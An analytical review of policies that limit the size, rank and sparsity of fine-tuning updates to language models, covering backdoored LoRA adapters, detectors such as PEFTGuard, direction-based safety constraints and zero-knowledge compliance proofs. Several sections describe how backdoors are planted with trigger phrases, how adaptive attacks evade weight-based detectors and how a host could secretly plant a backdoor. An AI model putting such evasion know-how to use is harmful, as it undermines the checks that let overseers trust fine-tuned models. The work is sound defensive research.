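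They tested the edit on 313 harmful requests in each language and had another model judge the answers. In Llama-3.2-1B, unsafe answers fell from 149 to 81 in Japanese and from 179 to 144 in Bengali, but rose from 109 to 115 in Hebrew. A 3-billion-weight Llama also got slightly worse in Hebrew, while the Qwen models improved in every language shown. The models mostly kept their general ability, though the smallest Qwen model's mathematics score fell from 7.8% to 5.3%.

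The rank limit made almost no difference. In Llama-3.2-1B, the edit reduced the average rate of unsafe answers from 28.3% to between 14.9% and 17.5% at every rank from 4 to 512. A policy could therefore set the rank at 4 without losing the benefit.

The limit on the number of changed weights would need to be higher, because an edit that is sparse in neurons changes whole columns. Each column has 2,048 weights in this model, so changing 100 neurons in one matrix changes 204,800 weights. Counting columns would be more natural, and gives a block-sparse policy on a smaller scale. This policy is an intersection of two simple limits if it names the columns in advance, but a union again if the columns can be chosen freely. Naming them in advance would be difficult, because Liang and colleagues found that the safety neurons for less common languages overlapped only weakly with those for English.

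Like a rank bound alone, an intersection of all three limits that permits this edit also permits its reversal.

### Intersections, unions and sums

An intersection requires an update to meet both limits, and a union requires it to meet at least one. Under a sum, the update can have two parts, each meeting one of the limits:

Δ = L + S, with rank(L) ≤ 8 and at most 5000 nonzero entries in S

The uniform and diagonal updates both satisfy the union and sum limits, but not the intersection limit. Adding the two updates together gives one that changes every weight and has full rank, so it violates the rank and sparsity limits and their union, but still satisfies the sum limit.

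The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes low-rank plus sparse updates as a way to get past LoRA's rank limit when training models from scratch.

A regulator might allow such a sum so that a company can use LoRA and also set a few individual weights. The fine-tuner would have to supply L and S separately, because finding them from Δ alone can be hard. The policy should also cap the norm of Δ, since neither part has a size limit.

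### How limits add up over releases

Companies update their models repeatedly. For a model that passes through versions W0, W1, …, WT, Shang and Chen propose a chain of proofs, each comparing a version with the one before it. The total change is the sum of the individual updates:

WT − W0 = Δ1 + Δ2 + … + ΔT

If each of T updates to a matrix has norm at most ε, rank at most r and at most k changed weights, their sum can have norm up to Tε, rank up to Tr and up to Tk changed weights. The size of the matrix also limits the total rank and number of changed weights.

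| Limit on each release | Largest total after ten releases | When the total stays within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm 0.41 | 4.1 | the updates largely cancel |
| Rank 8 | 80 | all updates share the same eight input or output directions |
| 5,000 changed weights | 50,000 | all updates change the same weights |
| 4 changed blocks out of 16 | all 16 blocks | all updates change the same blocks |

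The norm of the total change reaches the maximum only if every update points in the same direction. Ten updates at right angles to one another would give a total of about 1.3. The total can grow faster under a relative limit, because each release may enlarge the matrix whose norm sets the next limit. With a limit of 1% of the previous version's norm, 100 releases could change a matrix by 170% of its original norm.

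Some training methods accumulate rank on purpose. *ReLoRA* (Lialin, Muckatira and colleagues, 2023) repeatedly trained a low-rank adapter, merged it into the weights and started a new one. In a model with 350 million weights and a width of 1024, it used adapters of rank 128 and restarted every 5,000 steps. Most of the singular values for a single adapter were zero, but those of ReLoRA's total change looked more like those of full training. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, ReLoRA reached a perplexity of 17.27, compared with 18.23 for a single adapter and 16.83 for full training.

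Restarting alone did not help, because the optimiser's stored averages of earlier gradients kept pushing each new adapter in the old directions. Lialin and colleagues had to clear most of these averages and warm up the learning rate again. A company that starts a separate training run for each release does both automatically. *ScaLoRA* (2025) chooses a new low-rank adapter at every training step, so even a rank limit on each step would not keep the total rank low.

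### Thousands of small edits

The best evidence on accumulating norms comes from knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a model. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, studied edits to a feedforward matrix W. A vector k represents the question, and the edit replaces the matrix's old output for it, v_old, with a new one, v_new. In the simplest version, the update is

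ΔW = (v_new − v_old)kᵀ / ‖k‖²

This update has rank one and changes the squared Frobenius norm of W by (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖². The new output vectors tend to be longer than the old ones, so the norm of W grows. A larger norm leads to longer new output vectors at the next edit, so the norm grows roughly exponentially over successive edits. Limits on the size of each update can leave this feedback in place.

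*Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports that the edited matrices in Llama3-8B grew to more than ten times their original norm with MEMIT, a common editing method, and to twice their original norm with AlphaEdit, another method. At ten times the original norm, the total update is at least nine times as large as the original matrix. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that the norm also rose steadily when the changes came from fine-tuning a small part of the model.

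Theory gives little reason to expect that limiting each update will solve the problem. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) derives upper bounds on the norm under three methods of successive editing. These bounds grow at the same rates even if each update passes through a regulariser that never increases its norm.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues instead rescale every v_new to a fixed length, measured on the original model. By their analysis, this keeps the expected norm bounded no matter how many edits follow. After a stream of more than 20,000 edits to Llama3-8B, about 98% of the edits worked with this rescaling, compared with 51% for MEMIT without it. The rescaling does not limit rank, though. The edited matrix has 4,096 rows, so 4,096 rank-one edits are enough to give the total update full rank.

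### Checking against the original

Applying a policy's limits to WT − W0 at every release bounds both the total change and the change at each step. If two successive versions are both within ε, r and k of the original, they differ by at most 2ε in norm, 2r in rank and 2k in changed weights. Checking each version only against the previous one doesn't set a fixed limit on the total change, but a policy could add such checks to prevent abrupt changes between releases.

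Checking against the original gives the developer somewhat less freedom, because earlier releases use up the allowance. Dividing the allowance in advance works for norms but less well for ranks. A total rank of 8 spread over ten releases gives less than one new direction per release, so at least two releases would have to reuse old directions or leave the matrix unchanged.

Developers can avoid the problem by training each new adapter on the original model and discarding the last one. Every version is then W0 plus a single rank-8 update. Another option is to keep the thin matrix A fixed and train only B, since

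B1A + B2A + … + BTA = (B1 + B2 + … + BT)A

which still has rank at most 8. Lists of permitted weights or blocks work the same way, because adding two updates that follow the list gives a third that follows it too. Limits of this kind never accumulate, so a chain of checks is enough to enforce them. For norm bounds, and for rank and sparsity bounds that leave the choice of directions or weights open, the verifier has to keep the original model, or a cryptographic commitment to it, for as long as the developer keeps releasing new versions. Once the allowance runs out, the developer needs a fresh approval, and the newly approved version becomes the base model.

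## How well do the limits track changes in behaviour?

The limits track behaviour poorly. They rule out some changes that have no effect on a model's answers, and allow backdoored updates that are almost the same size as harmless ones. An update's effect depends largely on its direction, which none of the three limits controls. Researchers have had some success limiting the direction instead, although it is doubtful that any set of directions affects only safety.

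### Large changes with no effect

A hidden unit is a number that a network computes on the way from its input to its output. One row of a weight matrix produces it, and one column of the next matrix uses it. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units with ReLUs, and one output:

W1 = [1, 2; 3, −1] and W2 = [2, 5]

The semicolon separates the rows. For the input (1, 1), the hidden units are 1 + 2 = 3 and 3 − 1 = 2, and the output is 2 × 3 + 5 × 2 = 16. Now swap the two hidden units, which means swapping the rows of W1 and the columns of W2:

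W1* = [3, −1; 1, 2] and W2* = [5, 2]

The hidden units become 2 and 3, and the output is 5 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 16. The output stays the same for every input, because the network adds the same products in a different order.

The update to the first matrix is [2, −3; −2, 3]. It changes all four weights, and its Frobenius norm is √26, about 5.1, compared with √15, about 3.9, for W1. Its rank is 1 because a single swap adds one direction. In general, if the original matrix is square and invertible, the rank of the update is the number of units minus the number of separate cycles in the reordering. Moving each of 4096 units one place along, with the last going to the front, is a single cycle, so the update has rank 4095. If the weights are random with a typical size of 0.02, the update's Frobenius norm is about 116, which is about 280 times the 0.41 of the four example updates. Any norm, rank or sparsity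 bound tight enough to be useful would rule out this update.

Attention allows a wider range of such changes. In each attention head, a developer can multiply the value matrix by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect by applying the inverse to the output matrix. The model's answers stay the same, apart from rounding errors.

These false rejections matter little in practice, because ordinary fine-tuning does not reorder units, and a developer who had reordered them for another reason could restore the original order before a check. But they show that the limits partly measure how a model's weights are arranged. Harmful changes that pass are more worrying. A chosen update can destroy a model's safety even when random noise of the same size leaves it intact, a rank-one update can cause broad misalignment, and single neurons can control refusals. The limits might still be useful if such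 cases were unusual and most harmful updates differed from harmless ones in size, rank or sparsity.

### The claimed gap between benign and harmful updates

Shang and colleagues expect harmful updates to differ from ordinary fine-tuning, which they describe as small relative to the base weights, low in effective rank and, with adapter methods, sparse. They argue that planting a backdoor or removing safety training typically takes coordinated changes across several layers or large changes in particular subspaces. An attacker would then have to accept a much weaker attack or risk exceeding the limits.

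They give little evidence for this. Their description of ordinary fine-tuning cites no study. For harmful fine-tuning, they cite Raghuram and others on backdoors and Jain and others on safety fine-tuning, but only as examples of the attacks, and they give no norms, ranks or counts of changed weights for either. They also confuse the effect of the training method with that of the data. LoRA produces a low-rank update whatever the examples teach, and full supervised fine-tuning changes most of the weights even when it is harmless. A fair test would keep the method the same and change only the data.

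Two studies of backdoors come close to this. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained rank-16 adapters that turn a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights into a filter for malicious prompts. Some of the training sets included malicious prompts that began with a citation of an internet standard and were labelled "benign". After training on 546 ordinary examples and 25 of these, the filter let through every malicious test prompt that included the citation, while its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 95%.

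The average Frobenius norm of the backdoored updates was 0.4% to 2.9% higher than that of the clean updates, depending on the type of matrix. Lelle found that the spread of the norms across an adapter's 196 matrices, adjusted for their dimensions, separated all 30 backdoored adapters from the clean ones. But there were only four clean adapters, and they had learned one rule while the backdoored adapters had learned two. The backdoored updates may be larger only because the adapters learned a second rule, whatever its purpose.

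Shang and colleagues suggest setting a norm bound at two to three times the norm of legitimate updates, to allow for variation between training runs. A backdoored update whose norm is 3% larger than a clean one's would easily pass this limit.

The pattern also failed to carry over to other models. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. For the spread of the norms, the AUC fell from 1 in the 1.5-billion-weight model to 0.65 in a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, where the random seed affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did. In a small Llama model it was 0.56, although the average norm still separated the two groups perfectly. The threshold that worked at rank 16 also failed at other ranks, catching no backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagging every clean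 one at rank 32.

Lelle's results offer some support for a tight rank bound. With 25 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked 53% of the time at rank 8 and 100% of the time at ranks 16 and 32, while accuracy on ordinary prompts hardly changed. But an attacker controls the training data and can add more poisoned examples, so a rank-8 limit might only raise the number the backdoor needs.

### Concentrated updates

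Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, had many more benign adapters for comparison. For each of three models, they trained 100 backdoored adapters and 400 benign ones, all of rank 16. The benign adapters were trained on eight datasets, including general instructions, mathematics and code. The table gives the AUC for five measures of the update, averaged over the four attention matrices of one layer. A measure scores equally well whether it is reliably lower or reliably higher in backdoored adapters.

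| Measure of the update | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Spectral norm | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Largest singular value as a share of their sum | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Evenness of the singular values (entropy) | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Prevalence of extreme entries (kurtosis) | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

The two norms were the weakest indicators of a backdoor. A classifier that combined all five measures across the four matrices correctly separated 50 new benign adapters from 50 new backdoored ones for each model. The backdoored updates were more concentrated in their strongest direction, so their effective rank was lower than that of benign updates, the opposite of what Shang and colleagues predict. A simple link between a trigger and a fixed response probably needs fewer directions than a varied set of instructions.

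Lelle rejects this idea because several measures of concentration were close to chance. Yet Lelle's results also weakly support it, since the singular values of the backdoored adapters were less even, with an AUC of 0.81 overall and 0.92 in the feedforward matrices. Neither study shows any sign that backdoors need a higher rank. A rank bound of 16 would accept every adapter in the main comparisons, and a bound of 15 would presumably reject nearly all of them. A sparsity bound could not separate backdoored adapters from clean ones either, because a merged LoRA update changes nearly every weight regardless of what the adapter was trained to do.

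### What PEFTGuard detects

Shang and colleagues also cite *PEFTGuard*, a detector for backdoored adapters, as part of their motivation. To develop it, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) built a collection of 13,300 benign and backdoored adapters and trained a neural network to tell them apart. For Llama-2-7B, the network takes in the full updates to the query and value matrices of all 32 layers, about a billion numbers. It correctly classified at least 98% of the adapters it had not seen, for every dataset and type of attack.

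This is strong evidence that backdoors leave detectable patterns in the weights, but it doesn't show that the patterns are differences in size, rank or density. Sun and colleagues did not test those measures separately, and they leave explaining the patterns to future work. Detection is very unlikely to depend on rank, because a detector trained only on rank-256 adapters was still 96% to 100% accurate at ranks from 8 to 2048.

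The marks that backdoors leave seem to be specific to the kind of attack. Sun and colleagues trained detectors on one of four attacks and tested them on the others. In eleven of the twelve combinations, accuracy was between 50% and 64%, where 50% is guessing. The AUC was usually much higher, so some failures came from a badly placed threshold. Training on three attacks and averaging several detectors raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%. The detectors trained on one attack should have transferred better if all backdoors had simply been larger than benign updates.

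An attacker can also adapt to the detector. Sun and colleagues considered an attacker who trains a second detector on the same data with the same settings, then adjusts the adapter's weights in small steps to fool it. One version of this attack also got past PEFTGuard 65% of the time. The backdoor still worked in 79% of cases, and accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall. Sun and colleagues describe the loss of performance under such attacks as a considerable drawback for the attacker, but a backdoor that works four times in five seems good enough for someone who can publish many adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did not test this kind of attack, but they expect that an attacker could spread the update more evenly to hide it.

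Shang and colleagues say that a proof of compliance does not bound changes in behaviour, that an attacker can still do harm within the permitted class, and that the limits should complement behavioural testing and monitoring. This position is reasonable and doesn't depend on the claimed gap, because a limit can narrow the range of possible changes without separating good ones from bad. However, the evidence counts against their suggestion that staying within the limits would significantly weaken an attack, at least for backdoors at the ranks developers commonly use.

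### Why small updates still have side effects

The evidence so far comes from particular models and attacks. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues give a more general reason why small updates can have wide effects. They define spillover as half the average squared change in a model's output on a set of inputs that the fine-tuning was not meant to affect. They prove that, under certain conditions, fine-tuning that fits its examples must cause a minimum amount of spillover, even when the weights barely move.

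Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at zero, and its output is the sum of each input multiplied by its weight. A developer wants the output for the input (1, 1) to rise from 0 to 1. Gradient descent, the basic training method, moves the weights in the direction of the example, so it raises both equally and stops at (0.5, 0.5). This also changes the output for (1, 0) from 0 to 0.5. The update has norm 0.71, the smallest of any update that fits the example. The update (0, 1) also fits and leaves the output for (1, 0) at zero, but its norm is 1. A norm bound of 0.8 would therefore rule out (0, 1), and every update within the bound that fits the example would change the output for (1, 0).

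For larger models, the relevant directions come from gradients. Each fine-tuning example has a gradient, which gives the direction in weight space that changes the output for that example fastest. Together these gradients span what Awasthi and colleagues call the fine-tuning tangent space. The overlap γ measures how strongly movement in this space affects the other inputs. Precisely, it is the smallest root-mean-square change in their outputs, to first order, for a movement of length one anywhere in the space. The theorem states that

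spillover ≥ c × (γ × ‖r‖ / σ)²

where r is the list of errors on the fine-tuning examples before training, σ is the most by which a movement of length one can change the outputs on those examples, and c is a constant. In the two-weight model, γ² is 1/2, ‖r‖ is 1 and σ² is 2. With c = 1/2, which is the right constant for linear models, the bound is 1/8. The actual spillover is half of 0.5², which is also 1/8.

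The proof has three steps. First, fitting the examples requires the weights to move by at least about ‖r‖/σ. Second, gradient descent keeps nearly all of that movement inside the tangent space, because every step is a combination of the examples' gradients, and those gradients change little over a short distance. Third, movement in the tangent space changes the other outputs by at least γ per unit of length. The second step relies on the update being small.

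The theorem assumes that training uses squared error and gradient descent and ends with no error on the examples. There must be far fewer examples than weights, the examples' gradients must be clearly independent, and the initial errors must be small enough for the gradients to stay nearly constant. A norm bound can still reduce spillover by stopping the model from fitting its examples, but this also prevents the intended change.

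Awasthi and colleagues trained small models, including one with a single attention layer, on two groups of inputs. They then changed the labels for a few examples from the first group, fine-tuned on those examples and measured the spillover, meaning the effect on the second group. Spillover rose with the overlap between the groups. A penalty on weight movement substantially reduced how far the weights moved, but spillover remained large when the overlap was large. Distance between the groups did not prevent spillover either, and in one series of tests spillover was greater when the second group's inputs lay further from the fine-tuning examples.

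Awasthi and colleagues suggest that spillover may explain emergent misalignment, but they say this still needs testing on real language models. The bound may well be weak there because γ, the smallest effect over the whole tangent space, tends to shrink as the space grows. A Llama 3 model scores about 128,000 possible next tokens at each position, so even 100 tokens of training text involve nearly 13 million outputs. Some direction among so many probably has almost no effect elsewhere. Language models also train on a different loss, and spillover includes any change in output, even an improvement. The theorem therefore shows that keeping an update small does not rule out side effects, but it does not predict how large they will be in a given language model.

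### Limiting the direction of an update

If direction matters more than size, a policy could protect the directions on which safe behaviour depends. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, do this with a method called coupled weight and activation constraints (CWAC). They start from the approved model and a set of harmful prompts that it refuses. For a given weight matrix, they record the input vectors that these prompts produce and place them side by side as the columns of a matrix X. An update that satisfies

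ΔX = 0

leaves the matrix's output for all of these inputs unchanged.

Real inputs are too varied for this to hold exactly, so Peng and colleagues find the directions that the harmful prompts hardly use. They compute the eigenvectors of XXᵀ, which are at right angles to one another. The eigenvalue for each eigenvector is the sum of the squared components of the inputs along it. They keep only the part of the update that lies along eigenvectors with eigenvalues below a threshold τ. For example, if all the harmful prompts produced inputs along (0.6, 0.8), an update row of (1, 2) would become (−0.32, 0.24), which gives zero when multiplied by any of those inputs.

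The part of the update that remains can still change the outputs slightly, but the squared change, summed over all the recorded inputs, is at most τ‖Δ‖F². A norm bound is therefore more useful alongside a direction limit, because it caps this change. Direction limits of this kind also remain effective over repeated releases, as lists of permitted weights do.

The guarantee covers one matrix and the inputs recorded before fine-tuning. Updates to earlier layers change the inputs that later layers receive, so Peng and colleagues add a second constraint during training. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal vectors into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They identify features linked to refusal and penalise any change in them on harmful prompts. Nobody could check this constraint from the update alone, because it depends on the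 model's internal behaviour on chosen prompts.

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models on classifying film reviews and news and on solving school mathematics problems. The table shows the average share of harmful prompts that the models answered unsafely after fine-tuning. AsFT is an earlier method that discourages movement away from a direction associated with safety training.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | AsFT | CWAC |
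|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.5% | 18.9% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.0% | 17.6% | 9.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.5% | 33.7% | 24.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.2% | 29.5% | 10.1% |

CWAC kept average accuracy on the three tasks within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning, while AsFT lost 4 to 13 points. Each half of CWAC worked fairly well alone, but the combination was safest.

CWAC's protection weakened with more harmful training data and with a higher learning rate. When harmful examples made up half of the training data, Llama-2-7B gave unsafe answers 31% of the time with CWAC and 82% without it. When Peng and colleagues raised the learning rate to 0.0001, the share of unsafe answers with CWAC rose from 35% to 68%. They tested only explicit harmful requests, on models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

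Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, keep the idea of freezing chosen weights but change the coordinates first. Their method, WSR-Tune, also records a layer's inputs on safety examples and finds the eigenvectors. It then multiplies the weight matrix by the matrix of eigenvectors, so each new coefficient describes the response to one eigenvector direction instead of one original input. WSR-Tune freezes the coefficients with the largest gradients on the safety examples and trains the rest.

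This is a sparsity bound with named positions, applied to a rotated matrix. The rotation matters for sparsity because changing a single coefficient in the rotated matrix usually changes a whole row of the original weights. It doesn't affect the limits on size and rank, since rotating an update changes neither its norms nor its rank.

Kim and colleagues compared the two sets of coordinates on Llama-2-7B, using direct harmful requests and three jailbreak methods, which disguise such requests to get past a model's refusals. On their harmfulness score, where lower is safer, ordinary fine-tuning gave 53.8. Freezing 10% of the original weights lowered this to 34.0, and freezing 50% lowered it to 18.4. Freezing 10% of the rotated coefficients gave 14.7, so switching coordinates reduced the score more than freezing five times as many of the original weights.

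### Can safety be separated from usefulness?

A direction limit works best if the directions that matter for safety differ from those that matter for useful learning. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a separation in five Llama and Qwen models and did not find one. To estimate the candidate safety directions, they subtracted a model's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards and took the strongest singular directions of the difference. Then they fine-tuned the safe model separately on 20,000 mathematics problems and on 4,000 harmful examples.

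The useful and harmful updates had equal shares of their squared norm in the candidate directions, and these shares were no larger than in random directions. Ponkshe and colleagues also tested the effect of keeping only the part of each update in the candidate directions. For both updates, this part tended to have more effect than an equally large part in random directions. They conclude that the model is generally sensitive to change in the candidate directions. The difference in effect was sometimes small. In a Llama model with 1 billion weights, keeping the top three quarters of the directions gave a harmfulness score of 3.66 out of 5, compared with about 3.55 for random directions.

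They also tried to remove the harmful part of an update trained on data in which a fifth of the examples were harmful. Removing the candidate directions made the model less harmful but also worse at mathematics. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate and damaged mathematics less. A regulator who required developers to remove the candidate directions would get a safer model mainly by undoing the fine-tuning.

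These results are hard to reconcile with those for CWAC, which kept accuracy almost unchanged. Two differences probably explain much of the gap. Ponkshe and colleagues derived their directions from changes in the weights, while CWAC uses the inputs that harmful prompts produce. Ponkshe and colleagues also removed the directions after training, when the useful part of the update already depended on them. CWAC applies its projection during training, so the model can learn the task in another way. Peng and colleagues accept that safety is not linearly distinct and cite this as a reason to constrain activations as well as weights.

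Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts produce overlapping internal vectors, so protecting the directions associated with harmful prompts will restrict some useful learning. The effect was small for film reviews and school mathematics, but it could be larger for tasks closer to the protected subject, such as answering legitimate questions about toxic chemicals. A direction limit is also estimated from a particular set of prompts, and it offers no protection against kinds of harm that are missing from that set. A backdoor whose trigger produces unfamiliar inputs could lie almost entirely in the permitted directions.

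## How can compliance be checked?

Anyone with both the approved and the fine-tuned weights can check all three limits directly, usually in minutes. A company that fine-tunes models on its own servers can refuse to run training that would break a limit. When the weights must stay secret, the fine-tuner can offer a cryptographic proof of compliance. Shang and Chen's proposed proofs for rank and sparsity are based on sound ideas, but updates well over the size limit can pass their norm proof.

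### With both sets of weights

The verifier first confirms that the base model is the approved one by comparing its file's hash with the approved model's hash. A hash is a fingerprint of a file, 32 bytes long in the common SHA-256 format, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. The verifier then subtracts the base weights from the fine-tuned weights one block at a time, which takes little memory even for a large model.

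A verifier can compute the Frobenius norm or count the changed weights in a single pass through the weights. To estimate the spectral norm, σ1, the verifier usually multiplies a random vector by Δ and then by Δ's transpose (Δ with rows and columns exchanged), and repeats both steps. Each round turns the vector further towards the input direction that Δ stretches most, and the ratio of the vector's length after a round to its length before approaches σ1². The estimate approaches the true value from below, so a verifier who stops early may pass an update slightly over the limit.

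To test a rank bound of 8, the verifier can multiply Δ by nine random vectors instead of computing all its singular values. If the rank is 8 or less, the nine outputs lie in a space of at most eight dimensions, so at least one is a linear combination of the others. If the rank is higher, the outputs are almost certainly linearly independent. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, multiplying by the nine vectors takes about 150 million multiplications, while computing every singular value takes at least 69 billion.

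### Merged LoRA updates

The exact rank test fails on the most common kind of low-rank update. When a developer merges a LoRA update into bfloat16 weights, rounding alters it slightly, and the verifier recovers

Δ = BA + E

where E contains the rounding errors. Take a 4096-wide matrix with a typical weight of 0.02 and a rank-8 update of Frobenius norm 0.41. The typical rounding error is about 0.00003. The errors behave much like random noise, so E has a Frobenius norm of about 0.14, a largest singular value of about 0.004 and almost certainly full rank. An honest developer who trained at rank 8 would fail a rank bound of 8, and also one of 4000.

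One remedy is to tolerate small singular values beyond the eighth. The ninth singular value of BA + E can't exceed the largest singular value of E, so a rule could require it to be at most 0.005 in this example. If the eight real directions are equally strong, each has a singular value of about 0.145, far above the noise. But the tolerance would also let a fine-tuner use a strength of 0.005 in each of the other 4,088 directions, for a combined norm of 0.32, so the rule should also cap the combined norm of those directions at about 0.15. Both limits depend on the size of the weights and the shape of the matrix, so the policy would have to set them for each block.

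A developer who hands over A and B can avoid the need for a tolerance. The verifier repeats the merge and checks that the result matches the released weights bit for bit. The policy has to specify the merging procedure, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last bit of a few weights.

The simplest way to make compliance checkable is to keep the adapter in a separate file. The verifier then checks the hash of the base model and reads the update's highest possible rank from the shapes of the adapter's matrices, A and B.

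### When a host runs the training

A hosted service can offer LoRA only up to a certain rank, freeze all but a list of permitted weights, or shrink the update after each step, as Gouk and colleagues do. If customers never receive the weights, they cannot train outside these settings. The host also has the weights from before and after fine-tuning, so it can run the direct checks before it deploys a model.

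This protects the host from its customers but does not help a customer or regulator who distrusts the host. Shang and Chen describe a cloud service that promises updates of rank 4 at most but secretly makes a rank-20 change to plant a backdoor, while the customer sees only the model's answers.

*vTune*, a method from 2024, lets customers test a fine-tuned model without access to its weights. Fine-tuning on the customer's data also plants a harmless backdoor, and a statistical test then looks for the backdoor in the finished model's answers. A positive result is evidence that the provider trained a model for that customer instead of charging for the original. The test does not show how large the update was or whether the provider added anything else.

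An inspector could run the direct checks at the host's site, without taking away a copy of the weights. Cryptographic proofs are for cases where the parties can't agree on an inspector or there are too many models to inspect.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

When an auditor can see neither set of weights, a commitment can tie the fine-tuner to particular weights without revealing them. In the simplest kind, the fine-tuner hashes the weights together with a random string and publishes the result. Nobody can work out the weights from the hash (hiding), and the fine-tuner can't later substitute different ones (binding). For a model with many blocks, the fine-tuner can hash each block, then hash the results in pairs until one hash remains. With 73 blocks, seven further hashes are enough to show that a given block belongs to the committed model.

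A zero-knowledge proof shows that the committed weights have some property and reveals nothing else about them. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists three requirements: an honest prover convinces the verifier, a dishonest one almost never does, and the verifier learns only that the statement is true. Formally, the last requirement is met if someone without the weights could fake a record of the whole exchange that looks like a real one, because then the real record can't contain any other information about the weights.

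In these proofs, the prover commits to the weights and then answers random questions. To avoid a live exchange, the prover can compute the questions by hashing everything published so far. This method, called the Fiat–Shamir transform, lets anyone check the finished proof later.

The proof applies only to the committed weights, so a company could commit to a compliant model but serve a different one. To rule that out, it would have to prove that its answers came from the committed weights. Liao and colleagues cite a system, zkGPT, that produces such a proof for GPT-2 in under 25 seconds, which might be fast enough for occasional spot checks on a model that small. The auditor also has to trust that the commitment to the base model is correct.

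### Rank: a polynomial at a random point

For a rank bound, the fine-tuner turns the update into a polynomial in two variables, X and Y. The entry in row i and column j, counting from zero, becomes the coefficient of XⁱYʲ. Take the 2 × 2 update

Δ = [1, 2; 2, 4]

Its polynomial is 1 + 2Y + 2X + 4XY, which equals (1 + 2X)(1 + 2Y). It splits into a polynomial in X times a polynomial in Y because the matrix has rank one. In general, the polynomial of a rank-r update is a sum of r such products:

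P(X, Y) = f₁(X)g₁(Y) + … + fᵣ(X)gᵣ(Y)

The fine-tuner commits to the polynomials of both models and to every f and g. The verifier then picks a random point, and the fine-tuner reveals the value of each polynomial there. In the example, at X = 3 and Y = 5, the factors are 7 and 11, whose product is 77. The update's polynomial also equals 77 at that point (1 + 10 + 6 + 60).

If the last entry were 5 instead of 4, the rank would be two, the polynomial would give 92, and the check would fail. A fine-tuner who knew the point in advance could choose factors that gave 92 there, so they have to make the commitments before learning the point.

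In practice the arithmetic uses whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime q, about 2²⁵⁵. Two different polynomials of total degree D agree at a random point with probability at most D/q. D is 8,190 for a 4096 × 4096 matrix, so a false claim about rank has practically no chance of passing. At rank 8 the verifier checks 18 values, regardless of the size of the matrix.

The argument is sound, but the protocol isn't zero-knowledge as Shang and Chen describe it in the first version of their paper. Each revealed value is a weighted sum of secret numbers, and nobody could fake the value for the base model without knowing its weights. The protocol leaks only a few hundred bytes per matrix, but someone with a stolen or guessed copy of the weights could use them to confirm that the copy was exact. The prover could fix this by keeping the values under commitments and proving only that they satisfy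 the equation.

The protocol also tests exact rank, so it rejects genuine LoRA updates that the developer has merged into 16-bit weights. A more elaborate proof could commit to each weight's error and show that it is small enough to come from rounding, but it would have to cover all 16.8 million weights in the matrix. If the developer keeps the adapter separate, the auditor hardly needs a rank proof, because the fixed shapes of the committed A and B already limit the rank. The protocol is therefore mostly useful for updates merged without rounding.

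### Sparsity: random weighted sums

To prove that at most k weights have changed, the fine-tuner commits to a list of claimed changes, Δ′, with zeros everywhere else. The verifier picks a random multiplier for each weight in the block. The fine-tuner must show that the sum of the new weights times their multipliers, minus the same sum for the old weights, equals the same sum for Δ′.

Suppose the weights go from (5, 2, 7, 1) to (5, 6, 7, 1), and the fine-tuner claims to have made only one change, raising the second weight by 4. With multipliers (3, 8, 2, 9), the weighted sum rises by 8 × 4 = 32, which matches the claim. If the fine-tuner had also raised the last weight by 1, the sum would have risen by 41.

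With random multipliers, an undeclared change goes undetected only if the errors cancel, which has probability 1/q. The fine-tuner must also prove that Δ′ has at most k nonzero entries. To avoid revealing their positions, the fine-tuner commits to a list of ones and zeros that marks the changed weights, then proves that the list sums to at most k and that Δ′ is zero wherever the list has a zero.

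The count still depends on the number format. The prover converts each weight to a whole number by multiplying it by a fixed scale and rounding. If the scale is too small, two different stored values round to the same whole number, and the proof treats a changed weight as unchanged. The policy must therefore require a scale that keeps every stored value distinct.

### Norm: random projections

The norm protocol is statistical. For each of m tests, a coin toss gives every weight a sign, and the fine-tuner adds up the entries of the update with those signs:

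z = ±Δ₁₁ ± Δ₁₂ ± …

This sum is a random projection of the update. For an update spread over many weights, z roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation equal to the Frobenius norm. The fine-tuner commits to each z and proves that its size is at most

τ = ε√(2 ln(2m/δ))

where ε is the norm limit and δ is the largest acceptable chance of rejecting an honest update. Shang and colleagues use 40 projections and a δ of 0.005 in the later version of the paper, which gives a threshold of 4.4ε.

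That threshold is very lenient. An update exactly at the limit has a typical projection of ε and would almost never reach 4.4ε. But each projection of an update of 1.5ε, which is over the limit, has only about a 0.3% chance of exceeding 4.4ε, so 40 projections catch it about 13% of the time. Shang and colleagues report that their test caught 498 out of 500, but the expected number with the settings they give is about 63.

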